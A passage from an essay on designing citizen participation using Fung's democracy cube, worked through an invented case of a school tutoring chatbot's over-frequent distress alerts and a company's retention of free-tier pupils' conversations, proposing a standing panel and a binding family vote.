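4. Start from the matching region of the cube, and change one position at a time if there is a reason to. The tool that Ovadya and colleagues provide for deciding how much democracy a decision needs can help with the authority axis.
5. Check that the decision matters. Fung warns against letting residents choose the color of park benches, because trivial participation disappoints people and gives participation in general a bad name.
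6. Settle what the cube leaves out, such as who sets the agenda and any formula for dividing money.
7. Write down what would show that the deficiency has shrunk.

In an invented example, a company supplies a tutoring chatbot to 300 secondary schools. The chatbot alerts the school when a pupil's messages suggest distress. After parents complain, the company proposes a deliberative poll of 600 adults on how the chatbot should handle what pupils tell it.

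That question covers at least two decisions, one of which is when to send an alert. A quick survey shows that 82 percent of parents approve of alerts, as the company thought, so it would learn little from the poll. School records show that the problem is too many unneeded alerts. The chatbot sends 2,000 alerts a week, and counselors judge that 100 of them needed attention. An average school gets about seven alerts a week but only one justified alert every three weeks, and staff have begun to ignore the alerts.

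The company and the parents want the same thing, so the deficiency is ineffectiveness. A better design is a panel of about 15 parents, teachers, counselors and older pupils who meet monthly for a year and set the alert threshold jointly with the company's staff. They try a threshold, review a month of anonymized results and adjust it. They also need to see a sample of conversations that triggered no alert, since otherwise they could reduce false alarms without noticing that they were missing more pupils in distress. The company may make the alerts more sensitive at any time but needs the panel's agreement to make them less sensitive. The measures of success are the share of alerts that are justified and the number of missed cases in the sample.

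The other decision is what happens to pupils' conversations afterwards. In the 120 schools that use the free version, most of them in poor districts, the company keeps the conversations to improve its product. It deletes them in schools that pay. Parents at the schools with the free version have objected twice, and the company thanked them but changed nothing. The company knows what these parents want and benefits from refusing, so this is a problem of justice, and another round of advice would probably end the same way.

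Here the families at the 120 schools should decide by vote. They don't have to deliberate, but the ballot should state what the company would charge for the version that is now free if it could no longer keep the conversations, because families may reasonably prefer the current arrangement to a fee. The result should bind the company at any turnout, without a threshold like Facebook's. Schools should send ballots home in every language their families use.

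The company is unlikely to offer this vote voluntarily, for the political reason Fung gives. The school authorities could require it as a condition of their contracts, which would also prevent the company from withdrawing the vote later. If the authorities won't, parents can hold their own ballot and send the result to the newspapers. The authority code for that ballot would be "communicative influence", and the parents should make this clear to families on the ballot paper.
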